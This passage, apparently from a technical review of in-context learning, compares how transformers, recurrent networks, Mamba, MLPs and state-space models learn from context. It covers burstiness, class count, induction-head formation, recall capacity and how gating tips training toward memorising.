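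Another set of 768 runs merged each example and its label into a single item, so the models didn't have to link neighbouring positions. Transformers then did equally well with learned position codes and with none. On Omniglot, in-context learning also appeared and faded at similar times whether or not the examples could attend to later ones. A decisive test would keep the image and label separate and swap only the position codes at a p(bursty) of 0.5.

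### From characters to stories

To see whether the ranking holds for text, Lee and colleagues trained all the architectures on TinyStories, a collection of about two million short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words a small child would know. Each model had about 33 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, and trained on 5.12 billion tokens in sequences of 512. They measured in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues do for language models, by how much prediction error falls between an early and a late point in the text.

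The ranking was fairly consistent. The transformers and Mamba had the largest falls, and RWKV, RetNet, H3 and Hyena came next as a group. These seven had also done best on the tasks that memorising cannot solve, and all but RetNet had learned in context from bursty images. Transformers improve abruptly when induction heads form, and most of the architectures also improved abruptly at some point in training, even though most have no attention heads.

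Scores on text did not always match those on the earlier tasks. S4 and H3 scored almost the same on text, but H3 had done much better on the earlier tasks. The plain RNN scored poorly on text, although it had beaten both convolutional networks in the best Omniglot runs. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the text sequences are longer, with 512 items in a TinyStories sequence compared with 17 in an Omniglot prompt. RetNet's good score on text is another sign that its failure on Omniglot reflected the training data. All the models used the same text, so the experiment compares their abilities but doesn't show how each architecture would respond to more or less bursty text.

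A final test was closer to how people prompt large language models. The experimenters wrote 200 pairs of sentences in which something happens to a girl and the second sentence calls her happy or sad. They put several pairs into a prompt and asked the model for the last word of another pair. Accuracy rose with the first few examples, then levelled off. The experimenters attribute the rise to the models learning that the answer should be one of the two words, which is much less than learning the task.

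Lee and colleagues then swapped "happy" and "sad" throughout, so that a model had to follow the examples rather than the words' ordinary meanings. Most architectures failed. Hyena improved steadily up to five examples of each kind, but it got worse with more examples in the unswapped version. They could not reconcile the two results. So at this scale, a large fall in prediction error did not enable models to learn a new labelling from a few examples.

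### Networks with neither attention nor recurrence

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a much simpler network, made of layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear function between them. It takes in the whole sequence as a single list of numbers and has separate weights for every position. It has no attention to compare items and carries no state from one item to the next. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) tested whether an MLP responds to the training data as a transformer does. They also tested the MLP-Mixer, which alternates between one MLP that mixes information across positions and another that processes each item separately.

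Their classification task resembles the bursty Omniglot task but uses points in eight dimensions instead of drawings. The points come from k clusters, and each cluster keeps one of 32 labels throughout training, so k corresponds to the number of classes. In the main experiments, each sequence contained four labelled points from each of two clusters, followed by a query from one of the two. Every sequence was therefore bursty, and both strategies worked. The memory test was modelled on the Omniglot one. For the in-context test, the experimenters used new clusters or swapped the labels of old ones, and the two versions gave nearly identical results.

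All three architectures memorised when there were few clusters and learned in context when there were many. The transformer and the Mixer switched at a somewhat lower number of clusters than the plain MLP. Class count thus has the same kind of effect in a network without attention. Burstiness stayed fixed in this comparison, so we cannot infer how an MLP would respond to a change in p(bursty).

With 2,048 clusters and enough computation, all three brought the error close to zero. With less computation, the plain MLP did slightly better than the transformer. Its error often plateaued at the level of guessing between the two labels in the context, then fell as computation increased. A network at that plateau can identify which labels are present but cannot yet match them to the right points.

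Tong and Pehlevan saw a similar switch in linear regression when they varied the number of functions in training. With few functions, each network behaved like a statistical estimator that picks among the training functions. With many functions, it matched ridge regression, which also works for new functions. The transformer switched at a somewhat smaller number of functions than the MLP or the Mixer. The plain MLP failed completely with more than 26 examples in the context, while the Mixer's error stayed near the lowest possible at every length tested.

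An MLP has no built-in operation for comparing two items. Tong and Pehlevan propose that it can still succeed because, if the training data are varied enough, any new input lies near one the network has already seen. If the network's output and the correct answer both change smoothly with the input, the answer that was right for the seen input is nearly right for the new one. To illustrate this, they trained an MLP on half of a set of symbols to judge whether two symbols were the same, then tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the unseen symbols was well above chance once the full set exceeded about 500 symbols, and almost perfect beyond about 4,000.

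This explanation also suggests that an MLP should struggle with inputs that have far more than eight dimensions, such as images, because the variety it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the worst case. A transformer can compare any two items through the product of a query and a key, so it should depend less on having seen similar inputs, which fits its earlier switch.

The MLP results weaken the case that the lack of attention alone explains the recurrent networks' failures. An MLP also lacks attention, but it has direct access to every example, whereas an LSTM must keep the examples in its state until the query arrives. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and Tong and Pehlevan often report the best configuration for a given amount of computation instead of an average over settings. They also trained on unlimited fresh samples, which favours the MLP,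 and they expect transformers to outperform MLPs when data are scarce.

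## Finding a matching example: attention against a fixed-size state

A recurrent network has to store every example in a fixed-size state until the query arrives, while a transformer can look back at the examples once it has the query. This difference affects both how easily a network learns to use the context and how many examples it can handle once it has learned to. A recurrent network that scores at chance may have too little memory, or it may never have learned to find the matching example.

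### How a repeated class trains the lookup

At the start of training, a transformer's attention is nearly uniform, so each of the 17 items in an Omniglot sequence gets about 1/17 of the weight. If the query's class appears three times, its label makes up 3/17 of the average that reaches the output. The output can therefore favour the right label before the network can match anything. In Chan and colleagues' sequences, the output equally favours the label of the second repeated class, so the network still has to learn to tell the two apart.

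In a bursty sequence, attending more to labels whose images resemble the query reduces the error, so gradient descent strengthens that attention. All three examples of the query's class contribute to this update. In a non-bursty sequence, the query's class is usually missing, so shifting attention rarely helps and the model gets almost no training signal for looking up the label of a matching image.

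The lookup also works on unseen classes because it depends only on the product of a query vector and a key vector. That product is large whenever the network gives two images similar vectors, whether or not their class appeared in training.

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, traced this process in a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier. The items are noisy points in 63 dimensions instead of drawings. Each sequence has eight item-label pairs, and there are 32 possible labels.

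The small network responded to burstiness, class count, variation within a class and Zipf skew much as Chan and colleagues' transformer had. But if any training sequences were non-bursty, the small network ended up memorising, because it could answer those sequences only by memorising. Chan and colleagues' transformer, which was larger, still learned in context when a tenth of its sequences were non-bursty.

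Reddy explains the results as a race between memorising and lookup during training. More classes slow down memorising, and more copies help the network learn the lookup faster. Once one solution brings the error close to zero, little error remains to train the other.

Accuracy on new classes rose in two stages. It crept up while the network learned to name any label in the context, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/32 to 1/8. Then it jumped to almost 100% as an induction head formed. To explain the jump, Reddy wrote down a simplified loss for a context in which the query's class appears once. With N pairs in the context and L possible labels, it is

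$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (L-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

$$z = s\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad z' = s\,\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+N}$$

Three numbers describe the network. The number p sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it, m sets how strongly the query attends to a label whose stored item matches it, and s measures how well the classifier identifies the labels that attention passes to it. The correct label's margin is z over the other labels in the context and z′ over labels absent from it.

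All three numbers start at zero, where a small change in m or p has no effect on the loss because both act only through s. Raising s does reduce the loss, with a slope of (L − N)/(L(2N + 1)), or about 0.04 in Reddy's setting. So the classifier learns first, by ruling out labels that are not in the context. Once s is positive, raising m reduces the loss, and once m is positive, raising p does too. Each increase strengthens the effect of the others, so the loss drops suddenly.

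Reddy tested this account by removing the easy task of ruling out absent labels. The test used only eight labels, each present once in every context, which makes the initial slope zero. Only two of six runs of a reduced model of the induction head then learned in context, and the full network also became unreliable.

### How much repetition helps

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) estimated how much sooner such a jump happens with repetition. Attention is sparse when it falls on only a few items, as both steps of an induction head require. In their simplest task, a network must learn to attend to the one relevant item among T items, each with d dimensions, and to transform it correctly.

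The loss first stays on a plateau. The network has to learn part of the transformation before attention gets any signal, and better attention then speeds up learning of the transformation. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the length of the plateau is proportional to

$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{B}$$

where B is the number of times the relevant item appears. Three copies therefore cut the wait to about a third, just as a context one third as long would. Muşat and colleagues likewise suggest that burstiness shortens the effective context, by bringing items of the same class closer together.

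The formula comes from a model whose attention ignores the content of the items. In an ordinary two-layer transformer on a similar task, the time was proportional to B^−0.8, so three copies would cut it to about 42% of the time with one copy.

Zucchet and colleagues also trained transformers on associative recall. When the number of pairs in the context doubled, recall took nearly five times as long to emerge, possibly because two attention layers have to become sparse together. Repeating the queried key in the context made recall emerge up to four times faster, even when the test sequences contained no repetition. When two particular keys were made more common across the whole training set, recall emerged twice as fast.

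Too much repetition was harmful because a network can then succeed in training by outputting the most frequent value in the context. The Omniglot sequences prevent this shortcut by including a second repeated class.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* proves a similar result for the training signal. If the relevant pair appears b times among a much larger number of other pairs, the gradient on the in-context circuit is b times as large as with one copy. In an Omniglot sequence, three of the eight pairs are relevant, so the gradient can be only roughly proportional to b.

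The same analysis gives a formula for how much memorising weakens this signal. Let f_r be the share of queries that are too rare to memorise, and f_v the share of the remaining queries whose answer in the context differs from the usual one. Once the network has memorised the usual answers, the gradient on the in-context circuit shrinks to a fraction

$$f_r + (1 - f_r) f_v$$

of its former size. If both shares are 10%, 19% of the signal remains. In the fixed-label Omniglot task the context never contradicts the usual label, so f_v is zero, and almost nothing remains once the network has memorised every class. The proofs assume a transformer with only attention layers, idealised embeddings and exactly repeated symbols.

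### Evidence that the circuits race

If the outcome depends on which mechanism a model learns first, slowing the learning of one should change which data produce in-context learning. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports an experiment in which a transformer learned to predict the next state in sequences drawn from a limited number of training tasks. With fewer than about 94 tasks it memorised them, and with more it formed an induction head. Few runs ended in between. When the experimenters slowed the learning of the induction circuit alone by reducing its gradients, the critical number of tasks shifted, although the architecture was the same.

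This result suggests one way architecture could change the effect of the data. A network that learns the lookup more slowly than another, relative to how fast it memorises, should need more varied or more bursty data before it learns in context. The experiment changed the speed artificially within a transformer, so it shows that such a change in data requirements is possible, but not that it explains the recurrent networks' results.

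Work on language models supports the link between repetition and induction heads. *Patterning* (2026) varied how much weight the training loss gave to tokens that complete a repeated pattern. More weight made induction heads form sooner and match more strongly, while suppressing these tokens almost entirely prevented the heads from forming.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) splits burstiness into frequency and reliability. Frequency is how often a token A returns after an earlier pair A B, and reliability is how often B then follows again. The bursty Omniglot sequences raise both. In the language models, induction heads were absent or very weak with a context of only 32 tokens. From this, the paper tentatively infers that induction heads need frequency above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.2, and reliability above a threshold between 0.1 and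 0.15.

### Storing pairs before the query is known

A network with a fixed-size state has to do the same job in a different order, storing the examples before the query arrives. When a label arrives, the network must join it to the preceding item and write the pair into the state. Any pair could be the one the query needs, so the network has to write them all and keep each one readable.

The simplest way to do this is to add up the products of value vectors v and key vectors k in a matrix H, and to multiply the matrix by the query vector q when it arrives:

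$$H = \sum_n v_n k_n^\top, \qquad Hq = v_*(k_* \cdot q) + \sum_{n \neq *} v_n (k_n \cdot q)$$

The term with the asterisk is the pair the query is meant to retrieve, and the remaining sum is interference from the other pairs. The interference disappears only if the keys are perpendicular to one another, and an N-dimensional space has at most N mutually perpendicular directions.

Attention computes the same products of keys and queries, but it applies an exponential to each product before adding them up. Suppose the matching key scores 5 and seven other keys score 1 each. The match supplies 5/12 of the linear total, or 42%, but it gets 89% of the weight after the exponential. A linear state adds the pairs together before the query arrives, so it can't apply the exponential to each product separately.

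By this arithmetic, burstiness should also help a fixed-size state, since three copies of a pair triple its contribution to H. So the storage problem alone does not explain why bursty data had so little effect on the classic recurrent networks. Training may be part of the explanation. To improve how the network wrote a pair, the error signal from the query has to pass back through every later update of the state, and forgetting weakens this signal along with the stored item. An LSTM also has to learn how to compare keys with queries, because it has no built-in operation that multiplies a whole stored key by a query. The gradient analyses above cover only attention, so this explanation remains a conjecture for LSTMs and plain RNNs.

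### How much a fixed state can hold

The limits on storage are much better established. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, whereas any model with a fixed-size state fails once the string exceeds what its state can store. In their experiments, transformers also learned to copy more efficiently than state-space models and generalised better. Pretrained transformers were far better than pretrained state-space models at copying and retrieving text from the context.

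About two months earlier, in *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) had linked recall to the quality of language models. They trained 17 models, some with attention and others with gated convolutions, which use filters to combine nearby and distant items. The best gated-convolution models were up to 2.1 points worse in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Weaker recall of information from earlier in the context accounted for 82% of the gap. On associative recall, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion.

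These results predate most work on Mamba. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) worked out how Mamba performs recall and how large it must be to do so. They removed the gating and nonlinear functions from a single Mamba layer, which left a short convolution and a linear state. The convolution puts each key next to its value, and the state then adds up their products, as in the equation above. Recall failed completely without the convolution.

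The model saves space by giving symbols short vectors that are nearly perpendicular. Koren and colleagues compare this to a hash table, a standard way of storing many possible entries in a small space. When they translated a trained model's state back into the full vocabulary, they could see the stored pairs.

For a vocabulary of V symbols, N_f pairs in the context, embeddings of size D and N state values per channel, they derive the approximate probability of a correct answer to a single query:

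$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f + N}} - \sqrt{2\log V}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero. The state's capacity enters through the product ND, so a larger embedding can make up for a smaller N. Putting numbers into the formula with N = 16 and D = 64 gives the following:

| Vocabulary | Pairs in the context | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
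| 1,024 | 16 | 97% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 81% |
| 1,024 | 64 | 44% |
| 50,000 | 16 | 84% |

Doubling the number of pairs lowers accuracy slightly more than making the vocabulary almost fifty times larger. In general, ND must grow in proportion to N_f log V. Koren and colleagues also prove that any recurrent model of fixed precision needs this growth, because its state must hold enough information to identify the answer to every possible query.

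Full Mamba models, with gates and nonlinear functions, followed the same curve with a different constant. In pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, recall worsened as the number of pairs grew, and the model with the largest state retained the most. But the theory covers only the simplified model. The experimenters also reported the best of several runs for each size to measure capacity, so the results show what size makes recall possible but not how often training achieves it.

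The recurrent networks' failure on Omniglot probably had little to do with such limits. Eight labels chosen from 1,600 contain fewer than 90 bits, which is small next to the 12-layer LSTM's 768 memory-cell values, even if recognising varied drawings takes more storage.

### Where each design has the advantage

Recall is only part of in-context learning. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, study linear regression, in which each sequence has its own hidden rule and the network must predict every new output from earlier inputs and outputs. They add a complication: an output may depend on an input from earlier in the sequence. The network then needs three capabilities:

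- Assembling evidence means pairing each output with the input that produced it.
- Maintaining a belief means combining these pairs into an estimate of the hidden rule.
- Addressing means finding the earlier input to which the network should now apply the estimate.

The performance measure is regret, the network's squared error minus the best possible predictor's, added up over the whole sequence. Regret grows in proportion to the sequence's length for a network that never learns the task, and more slowly for a good one.

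State-space models are better than attention at maintaining a belief. The simplest one-layer models in each family can weight past evidence only by its age. Linear attention, which omits softmax's exponential, gives equal weight to everything in a window, while the state-space model gives exponentially less weight to older evidence. Exponential decay is the best possible way to weight evidence by age. Even with the best window, linear attention's regret is at least 2/√3 times the state-space model's, or about 15% higher.

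Practical models can learn other weightings, but training still favoured the ones typical of their family. Arda and colleagues trained single-layer versions of a LLaMA-type transformer and of Mamba-2. When equal weighting was optimal, Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the transformer's regret, and when exponential fading was optimal, the transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's. Both gaps largely closed when each model started from parameters that favoured the opposite pattern. Both architectures could therefore represent either solution, and the gaps came from which solution training reached.

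State-space models can also assemble evidence with less memory when the relevant input always lies a fixed number of steps back. A convolution of the right width retrieves that input, leaving the recurrent state free to store the belief. Attention has to use its context window for both retrieving the input and storing the belief. In a test with a delay of 16 steps, the smallest transformer that performed well used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 that did.

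The ranking reverses when the network has to find an input by its content. In this version, each input has one of R keys, and the output depends on the last input with the same key. Attention with the exponential needs vectors whose width grows only as log R. A state-space model needs a number of state values roughly proportional to R, because it must store each candidate separately until the key arrives. Attention's advantage is exponential in width but not as large in total memory, since attention also stores a vector for every item in its window.

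This result requires the exponential. Linear attention has regret proportional to the sequence length at any fixed depth, no matter how wide the network is. The same is true of state-space models whose gates lack a sigmoid (an S-shaped function that keeps values between 0 and 1).

The proofs assume Gaussian data, keys that appear once per cycle in random order, and far fewer keys than the square root of the sequence length. The bound for state-space models also allows input-dependent transitions only in the first layer. Tests on two-layer models, which do not satisfy all these assumptions, showed the same pattern. As the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, the smallest width at which a transformer did well stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly. With 32 keys, a transformer without the exponential scored far below the best possible score.

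These theorems compare the best weights each architecture allows, and the width tests used the best run for each setting. Like the recall bounds, both describe what a network can represent. Omniglot requires looking up examples by their content, where attention has an advantage, but with so few candidates in the context, its advantage in width should be small.

### Adding a lookup to other architectures

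An experimenter can add the missing operation to an architecture and measure how much of the gap closes, instead of comparing finished architectures. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with small artificial languages in *In-Context Language Learning*.

Each language came from a random machine with 4 to 12 states that determined which symbols could follow at each point. A training sequence contained 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the tests used languages absent from training. A network had to work out from the strings which symbols could come next. Memorising the training languages doesn't help with new ones, so the task measures a network's ability to learn in context more than its preference for doing so.

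On a task that requires matching more than one symbol, Transformers did better than the other nine architectures, which included LSTM, Mamba, RetNet and Hyena. Unless the training set was very large, most of the others did worse than a simple program that counts which symbols have followed the last few. Every architecture except S4 succeeded at associative recall with 40 symbols when given 5,000 training examples, so success at looking up single symbols didn't carry over to longer matches.

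The transformers had developed what Akyürek and colleagues call n-gram heads, which extend the induction head from a single symbol to several. In an eight-layer model, heads in the second and third layers attended to the previous symbol, and together they gave each position information about the two symbols before it. A head in the fifth layer then attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the latest two symbols.

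The experimenters built fixed versions of these heads and inserted them into RetNet and GLA, a recurrent form of linear attention with gates. The matching rule was hard-wired, and the network learned only how to use the result. All models trained on 2,500 examples. Accuracy is the share of predicted symbols that the language allows:

| Model | No added heads | Match 1 symbol | Match 1 and 2 | Match 1, 2 and 3 |
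|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 0.800 | 0.814 | 0.925 | 0.940 |
| GLA | 0.526 | 0.819 | 0.929 | 0.946 |
| Transformer | 0.926 | | | |

Two heads were enough to bring both models up to the transformer's level, so most of the gap on this task came from the lookup rather than from the rest of the recurrent design.

A hard-wired head gives a recurrent model both the matching rule and access to a record of the whole context, in addition to its fixed-size state. The intervention therefore does not show whether the original models were unable to represent the lookup or only failed to learn it.

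Another test with language models helps separate the two explanations. The experimenters added such heads to models with 340 million parameters and trained them on 7 billion tokens of text. Perplexity fell from 16.55 to 15.86 for RetNet, from 15.65 to 15.24 for GLA and from 16.96 to 15.82 for a transformer. The transformer improved the most, although it can represent such heads without having them added. Ordinary training at this scale had evidently not made full use of them, even in the architecture best suited to them.

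### Tasks that favour a running summary

The advantage reverses on tasks in which the network needs only the current state. Suppose a network must compute the sum of a sequence of numbers modulo m, which is the remainder after dividing the sum by m. A recurrent network can keep a running total and discard each number after adding it. This is an example of state tracking, in which each input updates a hidden state according to a fixed rule.

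*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured how many training examples different architectures need for such tasks. The "induction" in the title refers to proof by induction, where one step is repeated, not to induction heads. The paper compared a six-layer transformer with a single-layer LSTM and a single-layer Dense-SSM, a state-space model in which the current input determines how all the state values mix.

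The training signal took three forms. The network saw only the final answer, or it had to give the running total after each input, or it read the whole sequence first and then wrote out all the running totals, a format known as chain of thought. These are the smallest numbers of examples that sufficed for sums modulo 2, with sequences of 2 to 10 numbers:

| Training signal | Transformer | LSTM | Dense-SSM |
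|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 549 | 21 | 27 |
| Total after each input | 313 | 4 | 2 |
| Chain of thought | 198 | 692 | 511 |

A number of training examples counts as sufficient if at least one of 15 runs succeeded with it, so the table shows the best case for every architecture. When trained only on the final answer, the transformer needed more than a quarter of the 2,044 possible sequences. On sequences of up to 20 numbers, it failed at every training size tested, while the LSTM needed 64 examples.

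The gap widened on harder sums. For sums modulo 5 with up to 20 numbers and a running total after each input, the Dense-SSM needed 10 examples, the LSTM 80 and the transformer about 2 million.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the networks reuse what they learn across sequence lengths. A recurrent network applies the same update at each step, so training on short sequences also helps with long ones. A transformer can compute the answer from the whole sequence at once, and it tends to learn a separate method for each length. With chain of thought and sums modulo 5, separate transformers for each length needed 28% as many examples in total as one transformer for all lengths.

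These figures describe what the networks learn from a given amount of data. The transformer could represent a solution in many of the settings where it was inefficient, since it eventually learned one. Unlike Omniglot, this task has a fixed rule for adding, so the network can store the rule in its weights and needs the context only for the numbers.

The results still make it unlikely that recurrent networks are simply harder to train. These networks needed far less data than a transformer when a short summary of the past was enough. They lost this advantage with chain of thought, because the network must return to the start of a sequence it has already read. In this format, the transformer needed 1,700 examples to learn sums modulo 5 with up to 20 numbers, and the LSTM needed 68,100. The Dense-SSM did not learn the task.

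## Mamba, and how its gate favours memorising

Mamba carries a fixed-size state, as an LSTM does. In the sweep by Lee and colleagues, however, it learned in context far more reliably than the LSTM when most of the training sequences were bursty. This dependence on the data may come partly from Mamba's gate, because how quickly a state forgets affects how soon the model learns the in-context solution.

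### Tasks that force in-context learning

Two groups tested Mamba in early 2024, shortly after it appeared, on problems that a network can't memorise. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) trained Mamba, S4 and a GPT-2-style transformer from scratch on each task. In most tasks, the network had to infer a new function from the examples in each prompt. The largest models had about 90 million parameters.

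With the same amount of computation, Mamba matched the transformer at linear regression, regression with only three non-zero coefficients, and imitating small neural networks. It did worse on decision trees, where the output depends on a chain of four yes-or-no tests of the inputs.

The gap was much wider on sparse parity, this time in Mamba's favour. Each input is a list of ten values, each 1 or −1, and the output is the product of two of them. The network has to infer which two from the examples. A two-layer Mamba learned this easily, while transformers with up to 24 layers did no better than guessing, even after a million training steps. A version of Mamba with S4's fixed state update also succeeded, so the input-dependent gate does not explain Mamba's success. Park and colleagues think the convolution or the multiplicative gates elsewhere in the block may matter more.

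Mamba failed at retrieval, however, while the transformer was almost perfect. In this task, the network read 32 key-value pairs of random vectors and had to return the value for each queried key.

Park and colleagues then combined the two architectures in a hybrid called MambaFormer, which alternates attention with Mamba blocks. It starts with a Mamba block, which supplies information about order, so the network needs no position codes. MambaFormer solved both parity and retrieval. A hybrid without the initial Mamba block also learned parity but took much longer.

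| Test | Transformer | Mamba | MambaFormer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector retrieval, mean squared error | 0.0000002 | 0.15 | 0.0000004 | Not reported |
| Random-machine languages, 15 passes through the data | 92.6% | 69.4% | 99.8% | 51.0% |
| Random-machine languages, 120 passes | 98.9% | 87.8% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
| Text from hidden Markov models, 64 examples | 84.2% | 87.1% | 79.6% | 96.4% |

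On the random-machine languages of Akyürek and colleagues, Mamba closed some of its gap with the transformer when given eight times as much training, so slow learning caused part of its early deficit. The hybrid had no advantage on the hidden Markov text, where the LSTM did best.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, compared Mamba with a transformer of about the same size, 9.5 million parameters. On linear regression, both nearly matched least squares, the standard statistical method, with up to 40 examples, the number used in training. Beyond 40 examples, Mamba's error rose substantially in all three runs, while two of the three transformer runs got only slightly worse. The researchers also extracted a prediction after each layer. On linear regression, both architectures' predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, much like the steps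 of an optimisation algorithm. With 160 examples, Mamba's predictions were good in the middle layers but got worse in the later ones.

S4 did much worse than either, which Grazzi and colleagues attribute to its fixed state update. But when Park and colleagues put S4's update into Mamba's block, most of the gap on linear regression closed, which suggests that the block's design mattered more for that task than the input-dependent gate. The gate made more difference on the neural-network and decision-tree tasks.

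Hybrids have since spread to large language models. Recent Qwen and Nemotron models combine the two kinds of layer and still rely on attention for retrieval, as Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Importance of Gating*.

### A task that memorising nearly solves

Tong and colleagues tested Mamba on a task that it can partly solve by memorising. The task has P fixed items, each with a usual label of 1 or −1. A sequence shows several items with their labels and then repeats one of them as the query. Before each sequence, every shown label flips with probability ε, and the right answer is the query's label as shown in that sequence. A network that memorises the usual labels is right with probability 1 − ε, and it has to read the context to do better.

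They analysed a stripped-down Mamba-2 layer with a single head. Its key, query and value matrices are fixed, so the network compares the query with the stored items from the start and doesn't have to learn how. Training changes only the output weights and one gate parameter, λ. For an example n steps before the query, the state retains a fraction

$$a = \exp(-n\,e^{\lambda})$$

A high λ means strong gating, which makes a small. If the items are perpendicular to one another, only the matching example contributes to the answer. The network's score in favour of the shown label is then

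$$z = \pm(1+a)\,u + a\,v$$

Here u is the output weight that links this item to its usual label, and v is the weight on the label in the context. The sign is plus if that label is the usual one and minus if it has flipped. The first term is the memorised answer and the second is the retrieved one. Forgetting barely affects the memorised answer, because the item arrives again with the query, but the retrieved answer depends entirely on a.

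Both weights start at zero. With the logistic loss that Tong and colleagues use, they initially grow at the rates

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)(1+a)}{2P}, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{a}{2}$$

The weight u belongs to one item, which is the query in only one sequence out of P. Flipped labels also push it the wrong way, which leaves a net signal of (1 − ε) − ε. Every sequence trains v, whichever item is the query, and a flipped label trains it just as well as a usual one. Multiplying the two rates by (1 + a) and a gives the growth of the two terms in the score, and their ratio is

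$$\frac{\text{growth of retrieval}}{\text{growth of memorising}} = \frac{P a^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)(1+a)^2}$$

The retention appears squared because forgetting weakens both the label that reaches the output and the error signal that trains v. If a is small, the two terms grow equally fast at about

$$a^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{P}}$$

Above this threshold retrieval grows faster at first, and below it memorising does.

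### More classes tolerate faster forgetting

The formula joins a property of the data to a property of the network. P is the class count and ε the share of contradicted labels, while a depends on the gate and the distance. Take ε = 0.1 and an example 16 steps before the query, the longest distance in an Omniglot sequence:

| Items (P) | Threshold a* | Largest exp(λ) that favours retrieval | Retained per step |
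|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.089 | 0.15 | 86% |
| 1,600 | 0.022 | 0.24 | 79% |
| 12,800 | 0.008 | 0.30 | 74% |

With 100 items, a network that loses a fifth of its state at each step starts out memorising. With 1,600 items it is close to the threshold, and with 12,800 it starts out retrieving. The number of items needed for retrieval, P, is (1 − 2ε)/a², so halving the retention quadruples it. The gate therefore moderates the effect of class count, since two networks that differ only in their gates can be trained on the same number of classes and one can retrieve while the other memorises.

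The same equations can include burstiness, although Tong and colleagues did not vary it. When copies of an item carry the same label, their retentions add up. Three equally distant copies therefore triple a, which makes the ratio about nine times as large when a is small.

A network that starts out memorising can still learn to retrieve. Once it has memorised the usual labels, v grows at a rate of 2ε(1 − ε)a instead of a/2. At ε = 0.1, that is 36% of the original rate. With no flipped labels, as in Omniglot, the rate is zero. *Invariant Learning Dynamics* similarly reports that almost no signal remains after complete memorising.

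As long as some labels flip, the time until retrieval overtakes memorising is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{a\log(1/a)}$$

The reason is a feedback between v and the gate. At first v grows slowly, at a speed proportional to a. Once v reaches about 1/log(1/a), the retrieved labels are useful enough for training to weaken the gate noticeably. A weaker gate raises a, which makes v grow faster, and the rest of the change is quick. If the gate were fixed, the wait would be much longer, on the order of 1/a².

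With the gate at the threshold for 1,600 items, moving the example from 16 to 32 steps back squares the retention, which reduces it from 0.022 to 0.0005. By the formula, this makes the wait about 22 times as long.

### Limits of the simple model

The derivation assumes a single layer, one matching example in the context, and nearly perpendicular items, which requires far fewer items than dimensions. Each item is also already joined to its label in the input, so the network does not need the first step of an induction head.

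The gate is simpler than the real one too. In Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *DAMI*, a paper on setting gates before training, the retention per step in Mamba-2 has the form

$$\exp\left(-e^{\lambda}\,\Delta_t\right)$$

where the step size Δ is a positive number that depends on the current input. Mamba-2 starts with exp(λ) between 1 and 16. Without the step size, it would retain at most 37% per step, and almost nothing would survive 16 steps. But step sizes usually start small. In Gated DeltaNet, a related model with the same gate formula, the bias alone puts them between 0.001 and 0.1. If exp(λ) is 8 and Δ is 0.01, the state retains 92% per step and 28% after 16 steps.

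This helps to reconcile two descriptions of Mamba-2. *Comba* (2025), which presents another recurrent model, describes Mamba-2 as designed to keep its forget gate close to 1, so that it retains nearly everything and has to learn to forget. Tong and colleagues treat the default gate as strong. The effect of a gate close to 1 depends on the length of the sequence. A state that retains 99.9% per step keeps 98% after the 16 steps of an Omniglot sequence, which counts as weak gating, but only 0.03% after 8,000 tokens, which counts as strong gating. Mamba's success on bursty Omniglot is therefore compatible with the theory.

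Mamba's gate can also protect memory by letting an irrelevant item pass almost without changing the state. In one test, Park and colleagues replaced about 90% of the examples in a regression prompt with an identical dummy, and Mamba outperformed the transformer. It did worse than the transformer when the dummies varied. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) analyses how such a gate trains when some examples carry a corrupting pattern. Tong and colleagues cite this work as evidence that gating helps to reject outliers.

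Forgetting probably does not explain why LSTMs failed on bursty Omniglot. With three randomly placed copies, the nearest one's label comes 3.5 steps before the query on average. If an LSTM's forget gate starts at 0.5, the state retains about 9% at that distance, which is above the theory's threshold of 2% to 3% for 1,600 classes. LSTMs may have failed because they have to learn to join items to labels and to compare them with the query, which the theory takes for granted.

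### Tests in full Mamba models

Tong and colleagues first trained the simple model, and both the threshold and the waiting time matched their predictions. They then trained a 24-layer Mamba-2 on a dictionary of 10,000 key-value pairs, with each key and each value eight tokens long. Each training sequence listed up to 512 pairs, with each token of a value altered with probability 0.1, and the network then had to produce the values for the first tenth of the keys. A network that had memorised the dictionary would get a whole value right with probability 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

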